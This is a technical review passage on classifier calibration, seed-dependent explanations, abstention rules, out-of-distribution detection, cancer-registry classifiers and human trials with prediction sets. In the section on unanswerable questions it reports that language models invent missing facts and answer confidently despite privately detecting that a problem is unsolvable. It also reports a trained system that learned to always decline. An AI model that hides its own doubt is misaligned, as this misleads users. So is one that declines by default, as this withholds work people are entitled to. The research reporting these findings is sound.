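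$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f + c_2 f_m}{c_1}\right)$$

Setting $c_1$ above 1 makes every network less confident, and setting $c_2$ above 1 increases the differences between networks without changing their average score. The method tries many combinations of the two constants on labelled examples held out from training, and keeps the one whose probabilities fit the labels best. On text classification tasks, five networks adjusted this way could do better than as many as 50 networks whose combined posterior was adjusted with a single constant.

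Recombination could use a similar correction, since it also produces a spread of unknown accuracy. A developer could stretch the recombined log-odds by a constant, choosing it so that the resulting probabilities fit labelled pictures. This might compensate for having only two versions of each specialist, but it could not reveal disagreement on pictures where the two versions happened to agree.

### Explanations that change with the seed

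Two networks can give the same answer for different reasons. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, fine-tuned a French language model 200 times to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces. They selected groups of networks with statistically indistinguishable accuracy, and texts on which all the networks agreed. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, to calculate how much each word contributed to the prediction.

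The correlation between explanations, which would be 1 if they were identical, was between 0.12 and 0.18 for one short news text and between 0.34 and 0.47 for another, depending on the group of networks. For one article, the explanations from two seeds mostly highlighted punctuation and conjunctions, while the explanation from a third seed highlighted political actors such as the government and the European Union. A reader who saw only the third explanation would probably have thought that the network understood the article's subject.

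Bogaert and colleagues compared these networks with a simpler model based on 19 features of the text, such as the proportion of adjectives. Training the simpler model always leads to the same solution, so its explanations never change. It was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 93.1 to 96.6 per cent for the fine-tuned networks.

The explanation method itself could have caused some of the variation. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) tested this in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* with a task that has an obvious right explanation. They trained networks to separate sentences containing the name John from otherwise identical sentences containing James. The explanations highlighted the name and hardly varied between seeds, so the method does not produce large variation on its own. When they replaced James with random words, only the absence of John identified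 the second class. The explanations for that class became less stable, with a typical correlation of about 0.7 with the average explanation, which makes sense because the method can only highlight words that are present.

Explanations were more consistent for networks that separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for those that separated news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that this is because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, but the tasks also differed in language and text length, so the cause is uncertain.

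Apicella and colleagues found a similar pattern in images. When they compared heatmaps from pairs of networks that had given the same answer, the most highlighted pixels often differed. In most of their experiments, changing the starting weights reduced the overlap more than changing the data order or dropout did, although the difference was smaller for images than for tabular data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites earlier evidence of the same instability for SHAP and integrated gradients.

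These results matter less to an accident investigator than to someone who wants a justification. The investigator wants to know why one particular network failed, and the reasons for other networks' predictions are irrelevant to that. As an example of someone who wants a justification, Bogaert and colleagues describe a person on trial who receives an automated judgment. If equally good networks would produce the same verdict for many different reasons, presenting one of those reasons as the justification is at least partly arbitrary.

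Combining explanations can make them more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by how strongly heatmaps highlight them, then compares the rankings from different networks to look for irrelevant cues. Individual heatmaps can change with the seed, but most of the correlations between rankings remained stable when the researchers retrained the networks. Apicella and colleagues recommend averaging the heatmaps of several accurate networks and reporting how often each pixel is among the most highlighted. For the shirt problem, a developer could then see whether the sleeves influenced most of the trained networks or only the one being examined.

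## Evidence on when a classifier should decline to answer

Retrained copies of a classifier can all give the same answer when they should have declined to answer. For example, if none of them trained on pictures of dogs, they may all classify a dog as a bag. Sureness explicability requires a signal that identifies such cases, and researchers have tested candidate signals on pictures unlike those in training, unanswerable questions and about a million cancer reports.

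### Ambiguous inputs and foreign inputs

In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, Schuster (2024) gives two reasons for a classifier to decline: the input may be ambiguous, with more than one class seeming likely, or it may be an outlier, too unlike the training data. An outlier may still belong to a known class. For example, a dog-breed classifier trained only on summer photographs may treat a husky in snow as an outlier, and the developer should then add winter photographs to the training data.

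Detecting an outlier requires only the training inputs, but detecting ambiguity also requires their labels. A single posterior often can't distinguish an outlier from an ambiguous input, because a classifier may give two classes 50 per cent each in either case. Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* that a classifier needs a spread of possible posteriors to express its own lack of knowledge.

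### Chow's rule for ambiguous inputs

The standard rule for ambiguity dates from 1970 and is named after Chow. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs $c$. Choosing the most probable class then has an expected cost of $1 - \max_i p_i$, so the system should decline when

$$\max_i p_i \le 1 - c$$

If declining costs 0.2, the system should answer only when the top probability is above 0.8. For the earlier posterior of 0.30 for t-shirt, 0.60 for shirt and 0.10 for coat, answering "shirt" has an expected cost of 0.40, so the system should decline. If declining costs 0.5, it should answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when the threshold is 0.8, top probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A system can therefore apply the rule without exact probabilities.

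Different errors often have different costs. Suppose missing a disease costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and referring the patient to a specialist costs 0.5. If the probability of disease is $p$, the expected costs of answering "healthy" and "diseased" are $10p$ and $1-p$. The system should answer "healthy" when $p$ is below 0.05, answer "diseased" when $p$ is above 0.5, and refer everyone in between. These costs are usually unknown in practice, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), which instead proposes limiting the share of cases the system may decline.

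### Calibration

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that it performs poorly when they contain significant errors. Developers therefore check whether a classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent probability are correct, and likewise for other values. A common measure sorts $N$ predictions into bins by their stated probability and averages the gaps:

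$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average probability}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Suppose that a classifier gives 90 per cent to a group of predictions of which only 70 per cent are correct. If declining costs 0.2, Chow's rule tells it to answer all of them, at an average cost of 0.3.

This matters for pairwise systems because the coupling rule changes the probabilities. In the earlier ten-class example, clipping reduced the top probability from 0.60 to 0.42. If the penalty for declining is 0.5, the classifier answers for that picture without clipping but declines with it. Šuch and colleagues do not report calibration in their preprint.

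Calibration on familiar inputs also gives no assurance about unfamiliar ones. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, show with a simple formula that the two aims can conflict. If $s$ out of $N$ observations belong to class 1, we can estimate the probability of that class as

$$\frac{s + a}{N + 2a}$$

where $a$ sets how strongly the estimate leans towards 50 per cent. With $a = 0$ the estimate is right on average, but after a single observation of class 1 it is already 100 per cent. With $a = 1$ it is a more sensible two thirds. Where data are plentiful, $a$ hardly matters. Where they are scarce, a cautious estimate has to be biased.

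### Detecting inputs that belong to no class

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs of a kind absent from the training data. A detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the top softmax probability, where a low value is treated as suspicious. Other scores measure how far the network's features for the input lie from its features for the training data. Open-set recognition is a closely related task in which a system must classify inputs from known classes and recognise those that belong to none.

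Researchers often report the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen foreign input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Researchers also set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, then count how many foreign inputs also pass.

A developer can also add an "other" class and train it on examples of things the system should not classify. Šuch and colleagues wanted a signal that needed no such examples, so they used the inconsistency among their 45 specialists, measured as the distance from the Bradley-Terry manifold.

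### Handwritten digits and a clothing classifier

They tested this by showing handwritten digits from the MNIST collection to a system of mini specialists trained only on clothes. The Bayes covariant distance, measured in log-odds, separated digits from clothes very well. The Wu-Lin-Weng distance, which is the minimum value of that method's sum of squares, did not. It was close to zero for most garments, but for many others it was in the range typical of digits. The digits formed two clusters, one with large distances and one with small.

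The researchers also trained decision trees to tell digits from clothes using only the distance. The tree for the Wu-Lin-Weng distance was more complicated, and they called it "not natural". They concluded that the Bayes covariant method clearly distinguished the cases the system should be able to answer from those where it should not be confident.

The cluster of small distances probably arises because the Wu-Lin-Weng formula gives little weight to disagreements about improbable classes. If all nine specialists for trousers confidently classify a handwritten 1 as trousers, the distance will be almost zero, however badly the other 36 contradict one another. The Bayes covariant distance gives all 45 specialists equal weight.

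However, that distance does not measure foreignness directly either. A picture of trousers is foreign to the 36 specialists that never trained on trousers, so their answers may contradict one another too. If these specialists gave extreme answers at random, with probabilities clipped at 0.001, the typical distance would be about 37 for trousers, compared with 41 for a digit if all 45 specialists answered that way. The clear separation in the experiment must therefore depend partly on how these specialists happened to respond to clothes and digits. Repairing one pair of classes also changes the distance, even for an ordinary garment.

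The distance would fail completely if the specialists responded sensibly to a digit by each giving 50 per cent to both of its classes, because their answers would be consistent and the distance would be zero. The signal requires specialists that are confident and wrong in conflicting ways.

The test was also easy. Digits are thin strokes on an empty background, while most garments fill much of the frame, so counting bright pixels might separate many digits from garments. The preprint does not compare the distance with the base network's top probability, which any softmax network already outputs. The decision trees learned their thresholds from digits, but a real user would not know in advance which foreign pictures to expect. The researchers also did not check whether garments with large distances were misclassified more often, so they did not test the signal on ambiguous pictures.

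### Why the researchers withdrew the test

Šuch and colleagues still included the sureness experiment in the manuscript they submitted to *Applied Sciences* in October 2025. In the published reviews of *Pairwise Coupling of Convolutional Neural Networks*, one reviewer objected that experiments on Fashion-MNIST alone made it hard to judge how the method would perform on more complex tasks. Another asked for more datasets and an explanation of how sureness explicability relates to open-set recognition. The remaining reviewer listed sureness explicability among the paper's "novel insights".

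The researchers replied that, after reviewing the literature, they no longer thought their experiments supported the section well enough. They called Fashion-MNIST "too simple" for out-of-distribution detection and removed the section, so they no longer had to explain the link to open-set recognition.

The researchers kept the other experiments on the same dataset and described them as proof of concept. This distinction is reasonable because a claim to detect foreign pictures covers everything that is not clothing, and success with digits is weak evidence of success with dogs or hats. The researchers removed the claim instead of testing it further, so its withdrawal does not show that the distance fails on harder pictures.

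### Harder tests of foreign inputs

A more varied set of foreign pictures might still not have been enough to support the claim. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. A network that separates cars from trucks may confidently classify a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features the network uses to tell trucks from cars. Its confidence reflects which of the two classes fits better, not whether the picture belongs to either.

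One study tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, using scores based on the networks' outputs, such as the top probability, to tell familiar images from foreign ones. With thresholds that let 95 per cent of familiar images pass, over 60 per cent of foreign images also passed on average. For pictures of striped textures, the scores were no better than chance. The opposite error, rejecting familiar images, was also common. Some ImageNet photographs have more than one correct label because they show several objects. The networks had low confidence in any single label for these photographs, and the scores could barely tell them from foreign images, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

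Scores based on features have a similar problem. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily, and a standard distance measure achieved an AUROC of only 0.537. Larger networks with more varied training have richer features, but even for the largest one they tested, a detector trained on labelled examples of both familiar and foreign images could not separate the two completely.

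Training with an "other" class helped only when the test pictures resembled the examples in that class. In one experiment, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and "other" consisted of cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as "other" but did badly on hamsters and mice. The digits test might have gone very well with an "other" class of printed letters, but this would have shown little about dogs.

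Disagreement between retrained networks does not solve the problem either. It reflects uncertainty about which weights are right given the training data, so it should shrink as the data grow, even though there are as many foreign inputs as before. When Li and colleagues approximated this kind of uncertainty for a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of foreign inputs got worse as they added training data.

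Grefsrud and colleagues reached a similar result on artificial data with two classes and two measurements per example, for which they knew the true probabilities. They tested six methods, including an ensemble of neural networks and dropout during prediction. All six were reasonably well calibrated where training data were plentiful. Far outside that region, none of the four methods based on neural networks reliably became less certain, and most reported almost no uncertainty. Their confident predictions there happened to be right on one dataset but were wrong on another. Two older statistical methods became less certain, though one of them behaved oddly in places. The researchers warn against generalising beyond their three small datasets.

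Neither study tested the Bradley-Terry distance, but the same objection applies to it, because training did not require any of the 45 specialists to learn what makes a picture a garment. Li and colleagues go further and call the whole approach "fundamentally flawed", which seems too strong as a judgment of every use. A score that measures something other than what we want to know can still be useful if the two usually agree, as they seem to have done for digits. But the objection shows that success on one kind of foreign input does not guarantee success on another.

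Declining is also not always the right response to something new. A hospital that buys a new scanner would prefer a classifier that still works to one that rejects every scan. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a collection of foreign images, detection improved on most of their tests, but accuracy on altered pictures of the known classes fell by more than 10 per cent.

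### Language models and unanswerable questions

For a language model, an ambiguous input may be a question that leaves out a necessary fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog, and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some contain false premises, some have no known answer, and others are mathematics problems with necessary information removed.

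In tests of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined ranged from nearly all on one dataset to almost none on a medical one. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced the share declined by 24 per cent on average, and reduced it even in mathematics and science. The models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to state this in their answers.

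These figures are for old models, and another language model judged which responses counted as declining. That judge agreed with human annotators on 88 per cent of a sample. Later benchmarks have tighter controls. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes each unsolvable puzzle by deleting one example from a solvable one, so the two versions are almost identical. A model that declines whenever a puzzle looks difficult should fail on the solvable versions. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes questions that are faulty from questions that are beyond a particular model's abilities.

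Training can change how often a model declines. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, so guessing never scores lower than saying "I don't know". In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, $c$ for declining and 0 for an error. To maximise its average reward, a model should answer only when its chance of being correct exceeds $c$, which is Chow's rule again.

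In practice, this reward often taught nothing useful. In a maze task with a safe square as the alternative to the goal, every $c$ of 0.3 or more soon produced a system that always went to the safe square. Once a system almost always declines, it rarely sees a success to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore changed the training objective to maximise

$$(1-c)\,\log p_S + c\,\log(1 - p_E)$$

where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success and error. The first term becomes hugely negative as successes disappear, which pushes the system to keep trying.

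On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting ($c = 0.8$) reduced errors from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and lowered successes by only 3.1 percentage points. If the ordinary version answered every problem, it got about one in five right, while the cautious version answered about 27 per cent and got two thirds of those right. This is still short of the 80 per cent that Chow's rule would require, partly because the new objective still favours occasional attempts at problems below the threshold.

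### An abstaining classifier for cancer reports

Staff at US cancer registries read pathology reports and record each tumour's details. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020), in *Why I'm not Answering*, trained a classifier to do part of this work, using about 320,000 reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. It performs six tasks for each report, such as identifying the organ where the cancer began and the tumour's histology, or tissue type, for which there are 547 classes. The registries wanted the classifier to decline no more than half of the reports and to be at least 95 per cent accurate on the rest.

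Each task has an extra output for "abstain", but no training report carries that label. The classifier learns when to use it from a modified penalty. If $q$ is the probability of abstaining and $h$ is the ordinary penalty for the remaining classes, the new penalty is

$$(1-q)\,h + \alpha \ln\frac{1}{1-q}$$

Abstaining reduces the first term but increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

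$$q = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{h} \quad \text{if } h > \alpha$$

and otherwise the best choice is $q = 0$. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.5$ and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.2. Then $h = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$, and the best $q$ is about 0.69. If it gives the correct class more than 0.61, it has no reason to abstain. A new report has no label, so the classifier must learn which features of the text tend to go with large penalties. The researchers adjusted $\alpha$ during training to balance accuracy against the number of reports declined.

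The table shows the results on new reports from the same two states.

| Task | Classes | Accuracy without abstaining | Reports declined | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (such as benign or malignant) | 4 | 97.9% | 0% | 97.9% |
| Site | 70 | 92.0% | 24.5% | 98.8% |
| Laterality (side of the body) | 7 | 91.3% | 43.9% | 98.5% |
| Histology | 547 | 77.6% | 38.8% | 90.3% |
| Grade | 9 | 76.7% | 24.1% | 83.4% |
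| Subsite | 314 | 65.1% | 20.4% | 73.7% |

Three of the six tasks met the accuracy target. An ordinary classifier was equally accurate on the reports that the abstaining classifier kept, so the extra class helped only by selecting which reports to decline. The paper does not compare this selection with a threshold on the ordinary classifier's top probability, which might have worked just as well.

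The table shows that the ordinary classifier gets the site wrong in about eight of every 100 reports. Declining 24.5 of those 100 reports avoids about seven of these errors, but the classifier would have gotten the other 17 or so right. If staff read every declined report and make no mistakes, declining is worthwhile only if avoiding one error is worth reading at least 3.5 reports.

The classifier also performed fairly well on reports from two other states, Utah and New Jersey. For site, it declined more reports (28.9 per cent), and its accuracy on the rest fell only slightly, to 98.1 per cent. For grade, it also declined more reports, but its accuracy fell from 83.4 to 78.2 per cent, so declining more did not fully make up for the change in the data.

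### The price of 97 per cent accuracy

The registries later required 97 per cent accuracy. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that achieved this on five tasks, using 1.04 million reports. It declined to classify site in 17.5 per cent of reports, subsite in 72.0 per cent and histology in 78.5 per cent. It completed all five tasks for only 13 per cent of reports.

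It also declined some cancers far more often than others:

| Histology | Correctly classified without abstaining | Declined | Correctly classified with abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast: ductal | 95.3% | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Breast: lobular | 79.7% | 85.7% | 13.7% |
| Breast: mixed ductal and lobular | 38.6% | 94.1% | 0% |
| Lung: small cell | 89.2% | 58.7% | 41.2% |
| Lung: adenocarcinoma | 93.5% | 87.8% | 12.1% |
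| Lung: non-small cell | 39.8% | 99.2% | 0% |

The classifier still answered in about 6 per cent of mixed ductal and lobular cancers, always wrongly. When it assigned a breast cancer to a class outside the four most common, it was right only 4.8 per cent of the time. These cases are too few to pull the overall accuracy below 97 per cent, so a registry that relied on that figure would trust the answers for rare cancers far too much. Separate thresholds for each class, which Fumera and colleagues proposed, might help, though probably by declining to classify nearly every rare cancer.

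### Why the classifier declined

In 2020, Dhaubhadel and colleagues used LIME to find the words that pushed the classifier towards abstaining. For breast, lung and prostate cancer, they compared 320 correctly classified reports with 320 that the classifier had declined. Words beginning with "metast" were important in 154 of the declined breast cancer reports, and favoured abstaining in 109 of them. This makes sense because the registries record where a cancer started, while a report on a metastasis describes tissue from elsewhere. Reports that mentioned several organs were also difficult.

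Missing keywords only partly explained why the classifier declined some reports, since the word "breast" appeared in 64 per cent of the declined breast cancer reports. LIME's results distinguished declined from classified reports better than the presence of a word did. But the researchers had no record of the true reasons for declining, so they could show only that LIME's explanations were plausible.

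The 2025 analysis used a faster method to explain about 13,000 decisions each for breast and lung cancer. Dhaubhadel and colleagues looked for patterns among them and identified four sources of error. Some reports contained conflicting evidence, and others contained too little. Some classes overlapped. Adenocarcinoma is a type of non-small cell carcinoma, but the classifier had to treat them as alternatives. In other cases, the label did not match the report, possibly because registry staff had also used other documents.

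The last two sources do not fit neatly under ambiguity or foreignness. A report may state its diagnosis clearly and still be impossible to classify reliably if the labelling rules are inconsistent or depend on information the classifier never receives. Declining such reports is sensible, but changing the labels or supplying the missing documents may be better. The researchers suggest such remedies but have not yet shown that any improves the classifier.

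### Whether an abstention has an explanation

Schuster argues that the possible explanations for an abstention depend on how the system abstains. In what she calls an attached system, a separate rule decides whether to reveal the classifier's answer. If the rule is a threshold, the only direct explanation is that the certainty was too low. In a merged system, such as the cancer classifier, the network learns abstaining as one of its outputs, so the usual explanation methods can show which features of the input led to it.

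Schuster cites an experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues, who developed a classifier that can abstain. They gave random labels to a tenth of the training images and added a smudge to each of those images. The classifier learned to abstain on images with the smudge, although no image had the label "abstain", and a heatmap highlighted the smudge as the reason. In another test they randomised the labels of all the monkey images, and the heatmap highlighted typical features of monkeys.

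The difference between the two kinds of system seems smaller than Schuster suggests. LIME can explain any number that a system outputs, including the top probability, so it could show which words in a report lowered the certainty. *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty* (Houston and Cosma, 2023) explains uncertainty without looking inside the classifier. One of its measures shows how varied the classes of the most similar training examples are, and others are meant to capture different sources of difficulty. A user can then learn whether a case resembles several classes or nothing in the data. Combined, the measures identified likely errors better than the classifier's own probabilities did.

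A pairwise system could similarly list the specialists that contradict one another most when its distance from the manifold is large. For an odd garment, these might rank shirt above coat, coat above dress and dress above shirt. The list would show a developer where the system is inconsistent, but not what in the picture caused the inconsistency.

Schuster thinks an outlier can always be explained, but not very informatively, because the explanation is only that the input is unlike the training data. This may underrate such explanations, since a radiologist would find it useful to know that a scan is unusual because the patient has a metal implant, which can't be learned from an outlier score alone.

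Schuster also questions whether a classifier is abstaining when it chooses an "other" class that it was trained to recognise from labelled examples. That class is one more answer, and the rest of a system may treat it like any other answer, as the software did in the Tempe crash.

### Laboratory tests and registry records

In a laboratory test, the experimenter knows which inputs are foreign, so they can easily count the detector's errors. But the experimenter also chooses the foreign inputs and how many there are. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of foreign inputs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. If half the inputs are foreign, 95 per cent of its alarms are correct. If only one input in a thousand is foreign, fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are correct, and the staff who check them will probably soon stop paying attention.

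The cancer registry records contain a realistic mixture of cases, including rare diseases and badly written reports. Tests on them can measure how much work a given accuracy target leaves for people, which no test on digits could. But some of the labels are wrong, so the true answers are less certain than they are for digits. The records also contain only cancer reports from the registries' usual sources, so they can't be used to test what the classifier would do with a document sent to it by mistake.

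Both studies of the cancer classifier used reports that people had already labelled, so the researchers could count errors among the answers it gave. Once a registry relies on such a system, staff may read only the reports it declines to classify, and then nobody will notice its mistakes in the reports it does classify. To detect those mistakes, the registry would have to keep checking a random sample of the classified reports. About 1,200 reports would be enough to estimate an error rate of 3 per cent to within one percentage point, but that sample would include very few of the rare cancers on which the classifier did worst.

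## Experiments with people who use classifiers

A specialist's estimate, a measure of doubt or a refusal to answer is useful only if it leads someone to a better decision. Šuch and colleagues did not test for this effect in either version of their paper. Other researchers have run trials relevant to most of the promised benefits, mainly with people recruited through the crowdwork platforms Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk.

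### Why this rather than that

The physician in the preprint suspects one disease, but the classifier indicates another. A person in this position usually wants to know why the classifier indicated that disease rather than the suspected one. Philosophers and social scientists have argued that most requests for an explanation have this form, even when the person only asks "why?". They call the actual outcome the fact and the expected alternative the foil. A contrastive explanation gives only the differences between the two. If both diseases cause a fever, the fever cannot explain why the classifier indicated one rather than the other, however much it contributed to the classifier's answer.

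A more accurate two-way prediction doesn't show the physician what in the scan distinguishes the two diseases. A pairwise system makes this easier to investigate, because it contains a network for exactly this pair, and a developer can apply an explanation method to that network alone. With an ordinary network, the developer could instead explain the difference between the two classes' raw scores. Either explanation could still misrepresent how the network computes its output.

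*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested contrastive explanations on 628 US crowdworkers. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. For example, the system suggested Pilates for a 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of Pilates. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which builds muscle better, but that Pilates does more for flexibility.

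To produce such explanations, the researchers scored each exercise with a weighted sum of how well it suited the person's fitness, goals and preferences. They fitted one set of weights to an expert's choices and another to the choices of ordinary people, which predicted the likely foil. For a suggested exercise $a$ and a foil $b$, each consideration $k$ contributes

$$\Delta_k = w_k\,\big(g_k(a) - g_k(b)\big)$$

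where $g_k$ measures how well the exercise suits the person in that respect and $w_k$ is the expert's weight. Positive values are reasons for the suggestion, and negative values are reasons for the alternative. A language model then turned these into sentences.

Participants completed five tasks alone, then 14 with one kind of support, then five more alone. The suggestions were right in 71 per cent of the supported tasks. The table gives the share of wrong suggestions that participants followed and their scores on the last five tasks, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

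| Support | Correct afterwards, without help | Wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 43% | 59% |

People learned more from a contrast with the predicted choice than from a one-sided explanation. The effect size, Cohen's $d$, was 0.35 (95 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.60), so the group averages differed by about a third of the typical spread between individuals. But accuracy during the supported tasks was about the same, at 56 and 58 per cent.

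The participants in the last row are closest to the physician's case, because they had already formed an opinion when they saw the explanation. Their advantage over the one-sided group was small enough to be due to chance ($d$ = 0.16, interval −0.08 to 0.40). They also felt less competent than participants who saw a contrast before choosing. Contrastive explanations may therefore be better for training physicians than for settling a disagreement about a particular patient.

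### Choosing from a short list

A classifier can also narrow the options itself. Conformal prediction is a method for turning a posterior into a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. The developer runs the classifier on $n$ labelled examples that it did not train on, and records 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct class. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of misses, the threshold $q$ is the value at position

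$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

when these numbers are sorted from smallest to largest. For a new input, the set contains every class with a probability of at least $1-q$. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th number. If that is 0.75, the set includes every class with a probability of 0.25 or more. The earlier posterior of 0.30 for t-shirt, 0.60 for shirt and 0.10 for coat would then produce a set of two, t-shirt and shirt. The guarantee requires new inputs to come from the same source as the examples.

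*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 people and three tasks: naming an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The lists gave no probabilities, but participants knew how often the lists contained the right label.

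| Task | Model's top answer correct | Average size of set | Effect of sets against no help | Effect of sets against three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (20 classes) | 83.3% | 1.7 | $d$ = 0.8 | $d$ = 0.5 |
| Emotions (10 classes) | 67.2% | 2.5 | $d$ = 1.0 | $d$ = 0.4 |
| Names (10 classes) | 91.1% | 1.8 | $d$ = 1.0 | $d$ = 0.7 |

These effects are large for such a simple aid. However, the sets helped most when they contained only one label, so much of the benefit may have come from showing the model's answer when it was confident. The trial did not test this, because no group saw only the model's top answer. On emotions and names, the model alone was also more accurate than people who used its sets (67.2 per cent against 59.1 per cent for emotions).

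*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) had 600 participants each label 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 classes. Participants without help from the model were right 41 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 63 per cent with the model's top answer and its probability, 64 per cent with the top ten answers and their probabilities, and 66 per cent with a conformal set. Having help therefore mattered far more than the form it took. The top answer was correct for 50 of the 80 photographs in the trial, or 62.5 per cent, so people shown only that answer did about as well as if they had always accepted it.

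On difficult but unaltered photographs, participants with sets of labels were less accurate when the sets were long. They were right 74 per cent of the time with relatively short sets (eight labels on average) and 53 per cent with long ones (over 50). When participants with a set mislabelled an unaltered photograph, the right label was in their set 60 per cent of the time.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not well defined. A physician who has calibrated probabilities and knows how bad each possible outcome would be can calculate which action is best. A set of two diseases does not show which is more likely, and the 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all patients, so it may not hold for the difficult ones. A specialist for those two diseases could provide their probabilities. None of these trials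 tested a prediction set combined with such a specialist, although this is close to what the preprint's physician wanted.

### Lists that leave out the right answer

In the trials described so far, people could choose a label that was not on the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared this version with a strict one in which people had to choose from the list. They collected 194,407 labels from 2,751 people for photographs in 16 categories. People alone were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and the classifier alone 84.8 per cent. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive setting of $\alpha$, presumably because those who rejected the list were usually wrong to do so.

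When people must choose from a classifier's list of labels, they will always be wrong if the list omits the right one. Suppose this happens for five images in 100, and a person alone would have labelled three of those correctly. The system then causes three new errors, even if it prevents ten others. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call such errors counterfactual harm and propose a way to keep this harm below a chosen rate. Using data from two studies with people, they found a trade-off between limiting it and raising average accuracy.

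Narrowing people's choices can help them outperform the AI that does the narrowing. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. Players who chose from a restricted set of actions did about 30 per cent better than players without help, and over 2 per cent better than the AI that restricted the set. The second gain is small but more important, because the AI alone was already far better than unaided players. However, the game involved a sequence of moves, which is rather different from a single diagnosis.

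### Confidence scores and explanations

A user should rely on the classifier when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Some groups of photographs in the labelling trial show directly whether people did this, because the model's top answer was always right or always wrong within each group. The researchers had altered half the photographs with effects such as blur, snow or frost. On the easy altered ones, the top answer was always right, and people who saw that answer and its probability were right 89.6 per cent of the time, so they rejected about one correct answer in ten. The table gives the results for the difficult altered photographs.

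| Photographs | Top answer correct | No help | Top answer and probability | Top ten and probabilities | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sets (30 labels on average) | 0% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Longer sets (91 labels on average) | 10% | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In both rows, people who saw the top answer and its probability did worse than people with no help. Seeing the probability did not prevent this, perhaps because the model's probabilities were unreliable on altered photographs. This is a problem for sureness explicability, because users most need a warning about foreign inputs. The trial could not isolate the effect of the probability, because no group saw the top answer without it.

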